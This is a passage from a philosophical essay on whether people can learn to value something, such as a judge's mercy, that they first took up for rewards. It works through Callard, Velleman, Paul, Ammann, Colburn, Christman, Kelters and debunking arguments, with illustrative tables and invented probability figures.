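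The contented judge, who took up mercy because merciful judges seemed happier, is harder to classify. She began as a self-cultivator, because she already knew that she wanted happiness, so Callard's account of Jane doesn't apply to her first months. But Callard allows that ambition can turn into aspiration, as when someone enters a career for what he expects to get out of it and discovers how much he has to learn about that way of life.

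Katsafanas describes such a change in his own life. He used to hate running, though he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. At every moment of a run he wanted to stop. He tried to make himself enjoy it, and he succeeded. Running became easier, and he began to notice things about it that he had missed, such as the satisfaction of continuing through pain and the sense of control over his tiredness. In the end he loved running itself, not just what came with it. This example supports the view better than Jane's does, since Jane sought the value of music from the beginning.

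### Does Jane need a special kind of reason?

Katsafanas thinks ordinary reasons explain both his running and Jane's listening. At each stage he had enough reason to run, and the reasons changed as he got fitter and noticed more. He also denies that Jane's vagueness about music makes her case special. People in the middle of a quarrel often don't know much of what is motivating them, but they still act for reasons.

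Wolfson makes a more detailed criticism by describing the music student in two ways. In the first, a piece of music has baffled and intrigued her, or she has noticed that other people get much more out of concerts than she does, and she takes the class out of curiosity. If asked why she is there, she can say that something in music appeals to her and that she wants to hear more of it. She already has this reason, and it comes from her present, partial grasp of music. If her enthusiasm flags, she can remind herself of what first drew her in.

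Wolfson's second student is more like the one who needs chocolate. She is bored by music, but believes it is valuable and feels guilty for not enjoying it. Wolfson thinks she is really interested in herself, and that the class could be about snail-racing for all she cares. But guilt and vanity are also reasons she has now. So neither version requires a reason that only her future self can fully understand.

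Callard's text predates this criticism but partly answers it. She agrees that people usually have some appreciation of the values they pursue. She also considers the suggestion that the value of music itself guides a music student, so we needn't mention the student's future self. She replies that it guides the student in a peculiar way, by leading her to seek her teacher's approval or to pinch herself. We can recognise these as responses to music, Callard argues, only by looking at what they develop into. Wolfson rejects this reply because he thinks seeking your teacher's approval is not a way of appreciating music at all.

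Wolfson and Callard also disagree about the student's dissatisfaction with herself. Wolfson treats it as one of her present motives. In the interview, Callard says it is an attempt to acquire a desire, not just another desire. She compares the aspirant to an arrow in flight, whose motion we leave out if we list only its positions. Wolfson thinks this complaint applies to Callard's own account, because its two faces amount to a reason the student has and a reason she doesn't have yet, with nothing in between.

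Wolfson seems to be right about the curious student. Her interest is an ordinary reason, and it is probably what moves most people who take such classes. Callard is right that the chocolate makes sense only as part of a longer project, but that project can come from an ordinary wish to know music better. Their disagreement matters little to whether people can learn values they took up for benefits, because Wolfson admits that even someone who starts without real interest may, by her own efforts, come to want to listen. His criticism does offer a more plausible account of when learning starts. It starts when something about the object first interests her, so a person who still sees only the reward hasn't started learning.

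### Acting the part

Aristotle's beginner and Pascal's convert both act like people they have not yet become. In *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) explains how this kind of pretending can work. He once studied Tae Kwon Do, in which beginners bow to the instructor and recite ritual phrases from the first class, before they could mean them. He says that most students come to mean them, though for some the ritual always remains an act.

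Velleman thinks that people who want to become generous often go about it the wrong way. If you give money away in order to resemble a generous person, you fail to resemble her, because that isn't why she gives. He thinks it works better to imagine that you are generous and act in that role, drawing on whatever tenderness you already have. Your generosity can then gradually become real.

Velleman applies this idea to a colleague who gave up smoking. The colleague could see that the long-run harm of smoking outweighed its benefits. But the harm of the *next* cigarette never outweighed the pleasure of it, since he could always stop after that one. He solved this by ceasing to think of himself as a smoker. Velleman suggests that he was pretending to be a man who had no craving and didn't like the taste, and that he got carried away with the pretence. This was partly irrational, because he was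 ignoring facts about himself. But it made him a non-smoker, and so left him with fewer conflicts among his reasons than before.

The smoker's pretence of being a nonsmoker worked because it kept his craving out of his mind, and he lost little by ignoring it. A judge who plays the part of a merciful judge might ignore the victims, even though what happened to them also bears on the sentence. People can also grow into bad parts. A nervous recruit who acts brutally to impress his unit may no longer be pretending after a year. Velleman explains how a part can become someone's own, but a person can make a value fully her own without having learned it.

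### Choosing to become someone with other values

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a problem about the decision to take up a value in the first place. Some experiences teach you something you could not have known without having them, and also change what you care about. Her best-known example is having a child. On the usual theory of rational choice, you should compare the expected value of each option, as Pascal did in his wager. But you can't say how good parenthood would be for you until you are a parent, and by then you may be judging it by different values.

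Suppose a severe judge is considering whether to become a merciful one, and suppose, unrealistically, that she can put numbers on the two careers.

| | Career as a severe judge | Career as a merciful judge |
|---|---|---|
| By her present values | 8 | 3 |
| By the values she would acquire | 2 | 9 |

She should stay as she is if she judges by her present values, but change if she judges by the values she would acquire. It isn't obvious which set of values she should use. In real life she would also have to guess how the choice would look under the new values, because she doesn't yet know what merciful judges see in mercy. Paul suggests that a person can choose such a change to discover what it is like and who she will become.

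The problem helps explain why people so often start from the wrong kind of reason. The severe judge can't yet see what is good about mercy, but she can see that merciful judges are happy, and she already values happiness. Good argues, against Paul, that people can rationally choose moral change, and he gives admiration an important role. If the judge admires a merciful colleague, she may have begun to see what is good about mercy.

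The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, points out that Callard rejects an assumption behind the whole debate, that a single decision starts the change. On her account, people approach a value in small steps. Wolfson doubts that this is true of every case, because having a child isn't just more babysitting, and a parent can't drop out as a music student can. The contented judge, like the student, can practise leniency in minor cases and stop if she sees no value in it. If she continues, her later approval of mercy won't prove that she has learned its worth, since she would also approve of it if the value had merely been installed in her.

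### Four signs of a learned value

None of these writers offers a test for when a value taken up for its benefits has become a learned one, but their examples suggest a criterion. The value has become learned when the person

1. can say what is good about its object,
2. applies it to new cases,
3. corrects herself by it, and
4. would keep it if the original benefit ended.

Jane might meet all four conditions a few years after her class. She can explain why one recording of a symphony drags and another doesn't. She enjoys a composer who was never on the syllabus. She realises that she has been listening only for the tunes, and starts to listen to the harmony too. She still goes to concerts, though she is no longer graded.

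The fourth condition is the most natural test, and it detects people who never cared about the object for its own sake. Brad will stop listening when term ends. But people can also pass the test out of habit. A man who joined a church to meet customers may still attend after he retires, simply because that is what he does on Sundays. Others may pass because of sunk cost, the reluctance to abandon something because of what one has already spent on it. Someone who has sat through ten years of opera to impress her employer may keep her subscription after she leaves the firm, because giving it up would mean admitting that she had wasted those evenings. Losing the reward might even strengthen her attachment, since the opera is now all she has to show for them. The paid judge also passes. If her donor goes bankrupt and the drug is permanent, she will go on caring about mercy without being paid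 for it.

The same test can wrongly fail people who have learned something. Suppose the benefit was good company, and the company also kept the person in touch with the value. When her friends move away, she may gradually lose her feeling for it, just as people who really knew a language can forget it once they have no one to speak it with.

People can easily learn to say what is good about something without appreciating it. The opera subscriber may be eloquent about Verdi, and the ambitious judge can recite every argument for mercy. Other people appreciate a great deal but can say very little about it. A nurse may know exactly how to comfort a frightened patient and be unable to explain it. It seems fair to count her as meeting the first condition if she can point to what matters in a particular case.

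New cases are a better guide, at least for detecting habit, because habits depend on familiar situations. A judge who routinely takes a third off burglars' sentences may not know what mercy requires for a company director who has poisoned a river. But she could also apply her rule mechanically and take a third off his sentence too.

Self-correction is the best evidence of whether a person has learned a value. Habit leads her to repeat what she did before, and past investment gives her a motive to defend it. Neither easily explains why she would use the value to find fault with her own record, including the parts she sacrificed most for. This isn't proof, because she may be correcting herself to please an audience, but if she does it privately and loses something by it, she has probably come to appreciate the value for herself.

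Someone can meet all four conditions and still be wrong about what is valuable. Imagine a duellist who can explain what is fine about honour, recognises insults in unfamiliar situations, reproaches himself for a moment's cowardice, and goes on fighting after duels have cost him his fortune. If that sort of honour isn't worth having, he hasn't learned its worth, however well he has mastered the practice. Callard accepts this result for aspiration. She tells Marshall that "you cannot learn what is not the case", and concludes that nobody becomes bad by aspiring. The criterion is therefore useful only where we have independent grounds for thinking the object valuable.

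### The contented judge, ten years on

Suppose mercy is worth valuing in a judge. The contented judge has spent ten years among merciful colleagues, and her career could have gone in at least two ways.

| | At the start | Ten years on, if she has learned | Ten years on, if she has formed a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she says is good about mercy | Merciful judges are happier | It can spare a prisoner's job and his ties with his children | It is the way she sentences |
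| How she handles a new kind of case | She copies a colleague | She asks what the sentence will do to this offender | She takes off the usual third |
| What she counts as a mistake | Leniency that made her miserable | Leniency that she gave to fluent offenders and denied to tongue-tied ones who were just as harmless | A departure from her usual practice |
| What she does if mercy stops making her happy | She gives it up | She keeps it | She keeps it |

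At the start she fails every part of the criterion, which is no cause for shame because she never claimed to know what mercy was worth. Ten years later, removing the benefit doesn't distinguish the two versions of her, since both would carry on even if the newspapers turned on lenient judges and made her miserable. Her response to her mistakes is better evidence. In one version she reviews the sentences she has handed down, sees that she favoured people who spoke well, and changes how she listens to those who don't. She didn't need to do this to be happy, and habit would have led her away from it.

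She probably couldn't say when the change came. But a new colleague may once have asked her why she was so lenient, and she may have been embarrassed to hear herself reply that it made her happy. Her embarrassment would be like that of Callard's student over grades, and would suggest that she was already looking for something in mercy besides her own contentment, even if she couldn't yet say what.

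Even so, her original motive would have affected which evidence she found. She chose her company because it was cheerful, and she read what her merciful friends read. If she spent those ten years listening to offenders and rarely to the people they had hurt, she may have learned how mercy helps a prisoner but not how it can harm other people.

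## The view that the process of change decides its legitimacy

Some philosophers think that how a person came to hold a value determines whether the change was acceptable. The contented judge, for example, came to hold hers by picking her company for its cheerfulness. These philosophers can admit that some values are better than others, but they think we can object to how someone's values changed even if the new values are good and she defends them well.

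### Daniel and Elsa

Nora Ammann defends this view with the example of two people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he listens closely for several weeks and goes to more concerts until he loves it. Elsa also starts out indifferent, but she joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses psychological pressure and mind-altering drugs to make its members love it. Ammann expects most people to find Elsa's change troubling and Daniel's largely harmless. Both end up loving jazz, so that outcome can't be what makes Elsa's change troubling.

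Ammann calls Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. She takes the word from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures of institutions. A properly elected parliament can pass a foolish law and a dictator can issue a sensible decree. Likewise, whether a change is legitimate doesn't determine whether the person ends up with good values. Ammann also concentrates on the process because when a person's values change, so do the standards by which she would judge the change, as they would for the severe judge who was considering a merciful career. It is unclear which standards should count, but we can still ask whether the change came about in an acceptable way.

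Her criterion is self-determination. A change is more legitimate the more the person directed it herself, and the more she could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel, an aspirant in Callard's sense, could have given up after any concert. Elsa may have gone to her first meetings freely, but after that the cult's methods exploited her psychology and weakened her ability to change course.

Ammann finds some value changes neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. In one example, Finley has no particular view of jazz until a website starts recommending videos about it, and a few weeks later Finley is going to concerts and reading books on jazz. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to explore jazz, the recommendations served the company's profits, and such sites can encourage compulsive watching. Ammann offers self-determination as a starting point rather than a complete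 account of legitimacy.

### Antidepressants, pills and bridges

One of Ammann's critics considers the simpler rule that a change is illegitimate if something from outside physically rearranges the brain. This rule covers both an iron rod through the skull and heroin. But antidepressants also act on the brain and can change what a person cares about, and hardly anyone would call recovery from depression illegitimate. Perhaps recovery is legitimate because patients take antidepressants voluntarily. The critic then imagines a patient who does so and, by bad luck, develops schizophrenia. He chose the drug but not the change, which suggests that a change is legitimate only if the person also approved of it in advance.

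That condition has its own problem. Suppose you are offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes you one per cent more like a mass murderer and more willing to take another. A decent person could approve of each pill before taking it and still end up much like a mass murderer. They could sign a contract at the start limiting the number of pills, but it would bind their later self to terms they no longer accepted.

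The antidepressant case fits the self-determination view well. Depression can leave a person barely able to direct her own life, and a drug that restores this ability makes her later changes more her own. The murder pills are a harder case because the man could have stopped at any point, so the process looks self-determined. Ammann could reply that the pills gradually removed his ability to correct his course by removing his wish to do so. But good changes do this too, since Daniel becomes less likely to give up jazz as he comes to love it more.

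Another critic argues that some changes are acceptable even though Ammann's criterion makes them illegitimate. He compares them to crossing a hanging bridge on which it would be dangerous to stop halfway. You and a wiser, better-informed version of you might both approve of such a change, even though you couldn't turn back in the middle. Ammann finds this argument appealing, but she doubts that there is just one wiser version of a person, or that we could find out what it would accept. She also admits that her criterion would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button somehow respected each person's right to decide. She accepts this because she fears that giving up on legitimacy would lead to much worse outcomes.

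The critic seems to be right about the bridge. An alcoholic who enters a clinic she can't leave for a month is directing her own life by giving up some control over it. The button is different because it would change billions of people without their consent.

### The fox and the grapes

Philosophers were asking about the history of people's desires long before Ammann. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes, declares them sour and stops wanting them. Elster calls the fox's new preference adaptive, because the fox formed it by adjusting his wants to what he thought he could get. The case is a problem for utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. Keeping the grapes from the fox would deprive him of nothing he wants. But he thinks the grapes are sour only because he expects to go without them,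 so his lack of interest can hardly justify keeping them from him.

People can also fit their desires to their circumstances on purpose. A dancer who ruins her knee may decide to care less about performing and more about teaching. Elster calls this character planning and has no objection to it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, considers several ways Elster's book might distinguish the dancer from the fox, and rejects them all. Elster describes the fox's change as purely causal, but the dancer's change presumably has causes too. He says that the fox's change happens behind his back, but hunger also arises that way and doesn't threaten anyone's autonomy. He also says that drives shape the fox's preferences, while the planner shapes hers according to her preferences about what to prefer. But someone who is always hungry might deliberately cultivate a taste for cheap food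 so that she could eat more of it, and then a drive would have shaped her preferences even though she planned the change.

Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues instead that character planning differs from sour grapes in leaving a person with coherent preferences. The fox in the fable stops wanting the grapes he can't reach, but he hasn't changed his mind about what makes grapes worth eating. Colburn thinks Bovens should look at how people formed their preferences rather than at the preferences they end up with.

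Colburn's own answer is that the fox is under covert influence. An influence is covert when it could not explain a person's attitude if she knew about it. The fox believes the grapes are sour only because he can't reach them, and he couldn't go on believing it for that reason if he noticed. The dancer, however, can know exactly what she is doing and carry on. In another example, which Colburn borrows from Crisp, a cinema flashes advertisements for ice cream on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. Audience members want ice cream at the interval and suppose they want it for its taste. If one of them learns about the trick, she may find that she has other reasons to want ice cream, or her desire may start to feel like a craving she would rather not have. Either way, the advertisement no longer explains a desire that she sincerely accepts as her own.

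Covert influence matters to Colburn because he thinks autonomy consists in deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. He claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for autonomy, and it is clearly not sufficient, since Elsa's cult could explain its methods to her on the first day and still use them successfully. Colburn also mentions David Zimmerman's worry about people with very few options who deliberately rid themselves of every desire that makes them unhappy. It is sad that a prisoner has to train himself to stop missing his family, even though he is planning his character quite openly.

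### Beth's new values

The history of a person's values also matters in debates about moral responsibility. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, asks whether responsible people must have a certain kind of past or must only lack a bad kind. In one of his best-known stories, a dean wants Beth, a philosopher, to be like her extraordinarily productive fellow philosopher Ann. He secretly hires psychologists, who conclude that Ann's unusual hierarchy of values explains her output, and then brainwashers, who give Beth the same hierarchy and erase every value that competes with it. Beth now stays late at the office to do work she would not otherwise have done. She is just like Ann in the relevant respect, but many readers think that Ann is responsible for her late nights and that Beth isn't.

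If they are right, the difference must lie in the past. Mele expects most of these readers to say the same if a brain tumour had changed Beth, so the difference doesn't depend on the scheming dean. Beth's history could matter because she didn't develop these values herself, as Ann did, or because her old values were erased. To decide between these explanations, Mele considers imaginary adults who have only just come into existence. If responsibility requires the right sort of past, they can't be responsible for their first act, but if it requires only the absence of a bad past, they can. The choice also matters for ordinary people's values, because nobody directs her own upbringing and nearly everyone would fail a requirement to develop all their values themselves.

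Some philosophers think that how a person acquired her values is largely irrelevant to her moral responsibility. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* defends this view. One could accept it and still condemn the dean. If Beth neglects her friends in order to work, perhaps we may blame her, just as we might blame Ann, but the dean still had no business changing her. Beth's story therefore supports Ammann's view only if we take it to be about what the dean did to her, not about what she is responsible for now.

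### Accepting the history of a desire

John Christman proposed a test in 1991 that applies directly to desires. Kelters (2022), in *Understanding the Ethics of Changing Moral Dispositions*, sets it out and criticises it. A person's desire is autonomous if

1. she did not resist its development when she paid attention to how it was developing, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention,
2. nothing that hampers self-reflection explains why she did not resist, and
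3. her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Beth's new devotion to work presumably fails, because she would have fought the brainwashers if she had known about them. Christman also discusses a woman who has been in a cult for two weeks and mindlessly repeats its creed. She may say she has no objection to what the cult did to her, but her acceptance doesn't count because that treatment caused it.

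Kelters replies with a case in which someone accepts the process before it begins. Linda's daughter needs an operation that Linda can't afford. A cult offers free healthcare to the families of fully indoctrinated members, and it checks that they are fully indoctrinated. Linda knows the cult will deprive her of sleep and put her under intense social pressure until she repeats its creed as mindlessly as the other members. She thinks it over calmly and joins. She passes Christman's test, but Kelters thinks the cult still does something awful to her, and that it would be no less awful if she had joined for companionship or a tax exemption.

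He thinks the problem arises because people can accept an influence for reasons that have nothing to do with the influence itself. This is another case of the problem of wrong-kind reasons. The operation gives Linda an excellent reason to agree to the indoctrination, but it doesn't show that sleep deprivation is a good way to acquire convictions.

### Annie, Bernard and the chanting crowd

Kelters explores what makes an influence good by comparing two people who give a tenth of their income to charity and think they should give a fifth. Annie watches accurate news reports about people whom her money would help. The reports tell her nothing new, but they move her to start giving a fifth. Bernard gets the same result by listening to a charismatic crowd chant "yay charity!" Both changes last equally well. Kelters thinks Annie's method was better, but Colburn's test gives no reason to prefer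 it, because both people chose their methods and Bernard can know just as well as Annie what changed him.

He explains this by what he calls a rationalizability requirement. As far as method goes, an influence on someone's moral dispositions is legitimate to the extent that it changes her by showing her reasons for the change. She must also change because of those reasons. Someone might be drawn to a religion by a song about how happy its followers are. If he is responding to their happiness, the influence may be a good one, but it isn't if he is responding to the tune. Kelters thinks we care about this for much the same reason that many people would refuse to spend their lives in Robert Nozick's imaginary experience machine, which supplies delightful experiences of things that aren't happening. We want our moral lives, too, to have some connection with what is real.

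A person can be shown a reason without being given an argument, and even without changing their belief. Kelters discusses Jerry, who is convinced that seat belts are useless. Jerry sees a crash in which a belt saves the driver, and he stubbornly explains it away, but from then on he sometimes wears one. Kelters thinks Jerry was wrong to keep his belief, but finds nothing wrong with how the crash influenced his behaviour.

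The requirement is one consideration among others. It matters more when a change is important or affects many people, and good results can outweigh it. If Bernard could not have become more generous in any other way, he was probably right to listen to the crowd. The requirement also does little to keep out bad values. Kelters admits that someone could make herself a racist by watching accurate reports of crimes committed by one group. It would be better if she saw more of the relevant facts, but he doesn't say how many are enough, since everyone's experience is limited. A careful propagandist can exploit this by leaving out a great deal without lying.

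The requirement is also not purely procedural. The reports showed Annie a reason to give only if other people's suffering really is a reason to give. If two judges disagree about whether a prisoner's loneliness counts in favour of leniency, they may also disagree about whether a prison visit is a legitimate way to become lenient. Kelters thinks that people with different moral views can still agree about clear cases, and this seems right about the chanting crowd. But this point helps less with disputed cases, where people most need a neutral standard.

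### Asking people how they want to change

We could instead let people set the standard for themselves. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that people have preferences about how their preferences form. You might be glad to acquire a taste for mushrooms by trying new recipes but object to acquiring it through hypnosis. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, apply the idea to websites like the one Finley used, whose recommender systems can predict users better by making them more predictable. Other researchers had proposed discouraging such systems from changing people's tastes more than a random selection of videos would. Ashton and Franklin object that users welcome some of the larger changes. They propose that the system estimate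 how a recommendation is likely to change a user and ask her permission before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content.

They concede that this would not end manipulation. A system could first change what people think about being changed, and then change everything else with their permission.

### Values that approve of themselves

That concession points to the view's main difficulty. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to want to obey her husband. She hates washing the dishes, and she disapproves of herself for hating it. She would say that her upbringing was good, but she would be judging it by standards it gave her. Similarly, Elsa will thank the cult for introducing her to jazz, and Beth has lost every value that she could have used to object. When people approve of how they acquired a value because they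 now hold it, their approval is very weak evidence that the process was acceptable. Disapproval is stronger evidence. If Elsa came to love jazz and still resented how it had happened, we would have good reason to take her complaint seriously.

Asking the earlier self instead would keep the new value from influencing the answer, but it would rule out some of the best changes people make. Kelters discusses Huckleberry Finn, who believes that it is wrong to help a slave escape, but helps Jim anyway after getting to know him and seeing what slavery does to him. If asked beforehand whether he wanted to become a boy who helped slaves escape, Huck would surely have said no. Asking the earlier self would also allow too much, because Linda agreed to her indoctrination and the man with the pills agreed to every pill.

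The available tests differ on these cases. Several of the verdicts are extrapolations, because the original sources do not apply the tests to all three people in the table.

| Test | Friedman's obedient wife | Huck | Linda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could she or he have changed course? (Ammann) | Hardly, as a child | Yes | Only before the indoctrination took hold |
| Would she or he have accepted the process on reflection? (Christman) | Perhaps, since she may reason quite consistently | Perhaps not, given his principles | Yes |
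| Was the influence free of anything necessarily hidden? (Colburn) | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |
| Did reasons for the change do the work? (Kelters) | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Did the process respect her or his wishes about how to change? (Ashton and Franklin) | Yes, but her upbringing shaped those wishes | Unclear | Yes, if agreeing to it is enough |

Christman's test works well for people whose ability to reflect is impaired, like the woman two weeks into the cult. It works less well for the obedient wife, who may reflect perfectly well by the standards she has. Colburn can also ask where those standards came from. He suggests that she may want to be obedient because her society offers so little to independent-minded women. If so, her wish to be obedient is a case of sour grapes. But parents could also raise a girl to obey and tell her frankly what they are doing and why. Most of us would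 still be uneasy, even though nothing was hidden from her.

Consulting people's wishes about how they change is more promising than it first looks, because a person can approve of a method without approving of where it will lead. A severe judge who thinks mercy is weakness can agree that judges ought to see the prisons they send people to. If the visits lead her to value mercy, she has changed in a way she had accepted, although she didn't want the result. This leaves room for real growth and still gives the earlier self a say. It doesn't solve the whole problem, since an upbringing or a cult can also teach people which methods to trust. For example, Huck's upbringing may well have taught him not to learn anything from a slave.

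Kelters avoids the difficulty in a different way, by not relying on anyone's approval. No amount of brainwashing can turn a chant into a reason. But we then have to judge for ourselves what counts as a reason, and our upbringing may have distorted that judgment too. I think the most defensible position combines the two ideas, so that a change is legitimate when the person had accepted the method in advance and the method worked by showing her reasons. Each condition can rule out bad changes that the other would allow, though neither gives us a starting point free of other people's influence.

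### What the judges agreed to

The visiting judge probably passes all of these tests. She could have stopped going to the prisons, she knows what changed her mind, and it was the prisoners' situation that changed it. She passes even if she had no wish to become more merciful when she went in.

The paid judge often seems the most like Beth because she too woke up with a new value, but she had consented to the change. Nobody deceived her, she knew what the drug would do, and she could have turned down the donor's money. She also knew that she couldn't stop the change once she had swallowed the drug, so she was in the same position as someone stepping onto the hanging bridge. Colburn remarks that a person might even plan her character by choosing to let an expert use covert techniques on her, because her decision to do so would be open. By most of these standards, the drug was a legitimate way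 for her to change. Only Kelters's requirement clearly counts against it, because the drug showed her no reason to value mercy.

Her case suggests that "legitimate" covers two questions. One is whether anybody wronged her by changing her values, and her consent largely answers that. The other is whether the way she came to value mercy had anything to do with mercy, and her consent has no bearing on that. Someone who freely chooses to have a value installed may be entirely within her rights, but she hasn't acquired the value by learning.

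The contented judge does well on self-determination because she changed slowly and could have gone back to her old friends at any time. She is also a clear example of character planning. Kelters would ask what changed her. If it was what she noticed about the offenders in front of her, her method was good, but if it was the warmth of her new friends, she is closer to the man who liked the tune.

Nobody manipulated the ambitious judge, and nobody asked for her consent, because she didn't know there was anything to consent to. Colburn's test distinguishes her from the visiting judge, which inspecting her reasons could not do. The hope of promotion made the arguments for mercy look strong to her, and it could not have kept doing so in the same way if she had noticed its effect. The influence was covert even though no one was behind it. This doesn't show that the arguments are bad. If she discovered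 this influence, reconsidered the arguments with the promotion out of reach, and still thought they were right, her belief in mercy would have a new explanation, one she could know about.

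## The view that learning requires responding to what is valuable

Suppose the ambitious judge reconsiders the arguments for mercy with the promotion out of reach, and still accepts them. No hidden influence now sustains her value. On a more demanding view, she has learned to value mercy only if she values it because it is worth valuing, and even a good process doesn't guarantee that.

Two people can both correctly believe that it is raining, one because she has looked out of the window and the other because he is a pessimist who believes it every day. The rain explains only the first belief. Similarly, if mercy is worth valuing because long sentences cause needless misery, then the visiting judge, who saw that misery and was moved by it, values mercy because of what makes it valuable. The paid judge doesn't, since a different drug would have made her value cruelty if the donor had been paying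 for that instead.

The comparison with rain is limited because the weather changes, which lets us ask what the pessimist would believe on a dry day. If mercy is worth valuing in a judge, it is probably worth valuing every day, and it is hard to say what anyone would think if it weren't worth valuing at all. We can still ask whether the visiting judge would have changed her values if she had found the prisoners thriving. And while we don't know whether mercy is worth valuing, we can ask how likely she was to change them if it is, and how likely if it isn't.

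### When a cause undermines a conviction

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, warns against moving too quickly from the cause of a belief to a verdict on it. All beliefs have causes, so having a cause does not by itself count against a belief. Kahane's example is Karl Marx, who had an agonising skin disease that reportedly causes self-loathing. Some people have suggested that the disease lay behind Marx's views on alienation, but to reject those views, we would still have to find flaws in the reasons he gave for them.

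Some causes do matter. If someone decides what to believe by tossing a coin, her belief has no connection with the truth, and she can't reasonably keep it once she realises this. Kahane calls such a process "off track". Motivated thinking is often off track too, as with a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite. An argument that uses the origin of a belief against it is a debunking argument, and it has this form:

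1. A certain process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That process does not track the truth about the matter.
3. So her belief is unjustified.

The first premise is harder to establish than it looks, because the argument works only if the off-track cause excludes any influence that does track the truth. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but this casts no doubt on relativity. The ambitious judge's hope of promotion might be like Einstein's lack of musical talent, if all it did was get her to read about prisons. If it made weak arguments look strong, it is more like the coin.

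A belief can also gain better support than it started with. Marx's illness might have driven him to look for good reasons, and those reasons could then have sustained his belief for the rest of his life. Kahane distinguishes this from rationalization, in which the original motive also makes the later reasons look good.

A successful debunking argument shows that a person isn't justified in believing something, but the belief may still be true. The argument also doesn't support the opposite belief, which may have an equally bad origin. For example, a judge may think mercy is weakness because severe judges win elections. Kahane argues that debunking matters most when a person has no further reasons for a value. If the only support for a value is the feeling that it is right, and that feeling came from something that doesn't track the truth, nothing is left to support the value. A person with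 other grounds can rely on them, unless the same feeling led her to accept them too.

### The promotion in numbers

Suppose we give even odds that mercy is worth valuing in a judge. Then we hear that a judge has come to value it. How much this should change our odds depends on how likely she was to come to value mercy if it is worth valuing, and how likely if it isn't. The figures below are invented.

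| | Chance that she changes if mercy is worth valuing | Chance that she changes if it is not | Probability that mercy is worth valuing, given that she changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 0.86 |
| Promotion on offer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53 |

Out of a hundred judges with no incentive, 60 change if mercy is worth valuing and 10 change if it isn't, so a change is fairly clear evidence that mercy is worth valuing. With the promotion on offer, 90 change if mercy is worth valuing and 80 change if it isn't. A change is now much weaker evidence, because nearly as many judges would have changed even if mercy weren't worth valuing. The ratio between the two chances determines the strength of the evidence, and it has fallen from 6:1 to 9:8.

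A colleague who admired the judge's change and then found out about the promotion should therefore lower her confidence that mercy is valuable from 0.86 to about 0.53. She shouldn't go below 0.5, where she started, because the promotion only weakens the evidence that the change gave her. The change would be evidence against mercy only if the judge were more likely to make it when mercy was worthless than when it was valuable, and a promotion doesn't usually have that effect.

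Other evidence keeps its force. Imagine that a researcher with nothing to gain finds that prisoners who serve shorter sentences reoffend no more often, and that this finding is four times as likely if mercy is worth valuing as if it isn't. On its own, it would take us from even odds to 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. Combined with the ambitious judge's change, the odds are

9/8 × 4 = 4.5,

or a probability of about 0.82. The finding has done nearly all the work, and the promotion has taken nothing away from it. But this holds only if we assess the research ourselves. If all we have is the ambitious judge's word that it is convincing, the promotion may have affected her judgment of the research as well.

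The calculation also assumes that the offer of promotion is not evidence about mercy. A committee might favour merciful judges because it has watched hundreds of careers and seen that they judge better. In that case, the offer should have made us think better of mercy before any judge responded to it.

### Street's dilemma

Natural selection resembles the promotion in that creatures with some values leave more descendants than creatures with others, regardless of what those values are worth. Street (2006) bases the best-known debunking argument in ethics on this point in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She argues against realism, the view that some things are valuable independently of anyone's attitudes, including the attitudes people would have after reflection.

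Street starts from the claim that our values are "thoroughly saturated with evolutionary influence". An animal that saw danger as a reason to approach would soon die. Almost everywhere, people care about their own survival, put their children before strangers, and think that those who do deliberate harm deserve punishment. If we had evolved more like lions, males might have felt called upon to kill other males' offspring, and females might not have held it against them. On Street's account, evolution shaped basic tendencies to feel that something is called for, some of which we seem to share with chimpanzees. People later built their considered judgments on these tendencies, but she doesn't think that genes dictate those judgments.

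Realists then have to explain how this influence relates to the independent truth about value. Street argues that if there is no relation, we are like people who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer the boat. They might arrive, but only by luck, and most of our values would likewise probably be mistaken.

If realists say there is a relation, the obvious proposal is that our ancestors survived because they could see what was truly valuable. Street thinks this is bad science because a simpler explanation is available. Parents who felt they had reason to feed their children fed them, and so left more descendants. Whether they really had a reason adds nothing to the explanation.

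Reflection may not correct for the drift. Street agrees that reflection has changed people's values a great deal, but we can assess one value only by relying on others, and if evolution distorted all of them, we are using distorted values to judge distorted values. Kahane makes a similar point about the philosopher Peter Singer's hope that reason can extend our evolved concern for relatives into impartial concern for everyone. In Kahane's example, a man spends his days counting the blades of grass in his own garden. It might be more consistent of him to count all the grass in the world, but if counting grass is pointless, he gains nothing by being consistent.

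This should worry anyone who wants to use evolution against one side of a moral dispute. If a severe judge dismisses mercy as a by-product of the tenderness that mammals feel for their young, the same argument applies to severity, because Street's list of evolved tendencies also includes a desire to punish wrongdoers.

### A realist reply

Realists can reply that evolution shaped what is good for us along with what we value. Skarsaune argues in *Darwin and Moral Realism* that evolution led our ancestors to value food, company and their children's welfare largely by making these things pleasant. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, then the things evolution led people to value are usually good, because they are pleasant, and nobody had to detect any independent truths to come to value them. Enoch (2010) defends a similar "pre-established harmony" in *The epistemological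 challenge to metanormative realism*, but he starts from the assumption that survival is good.

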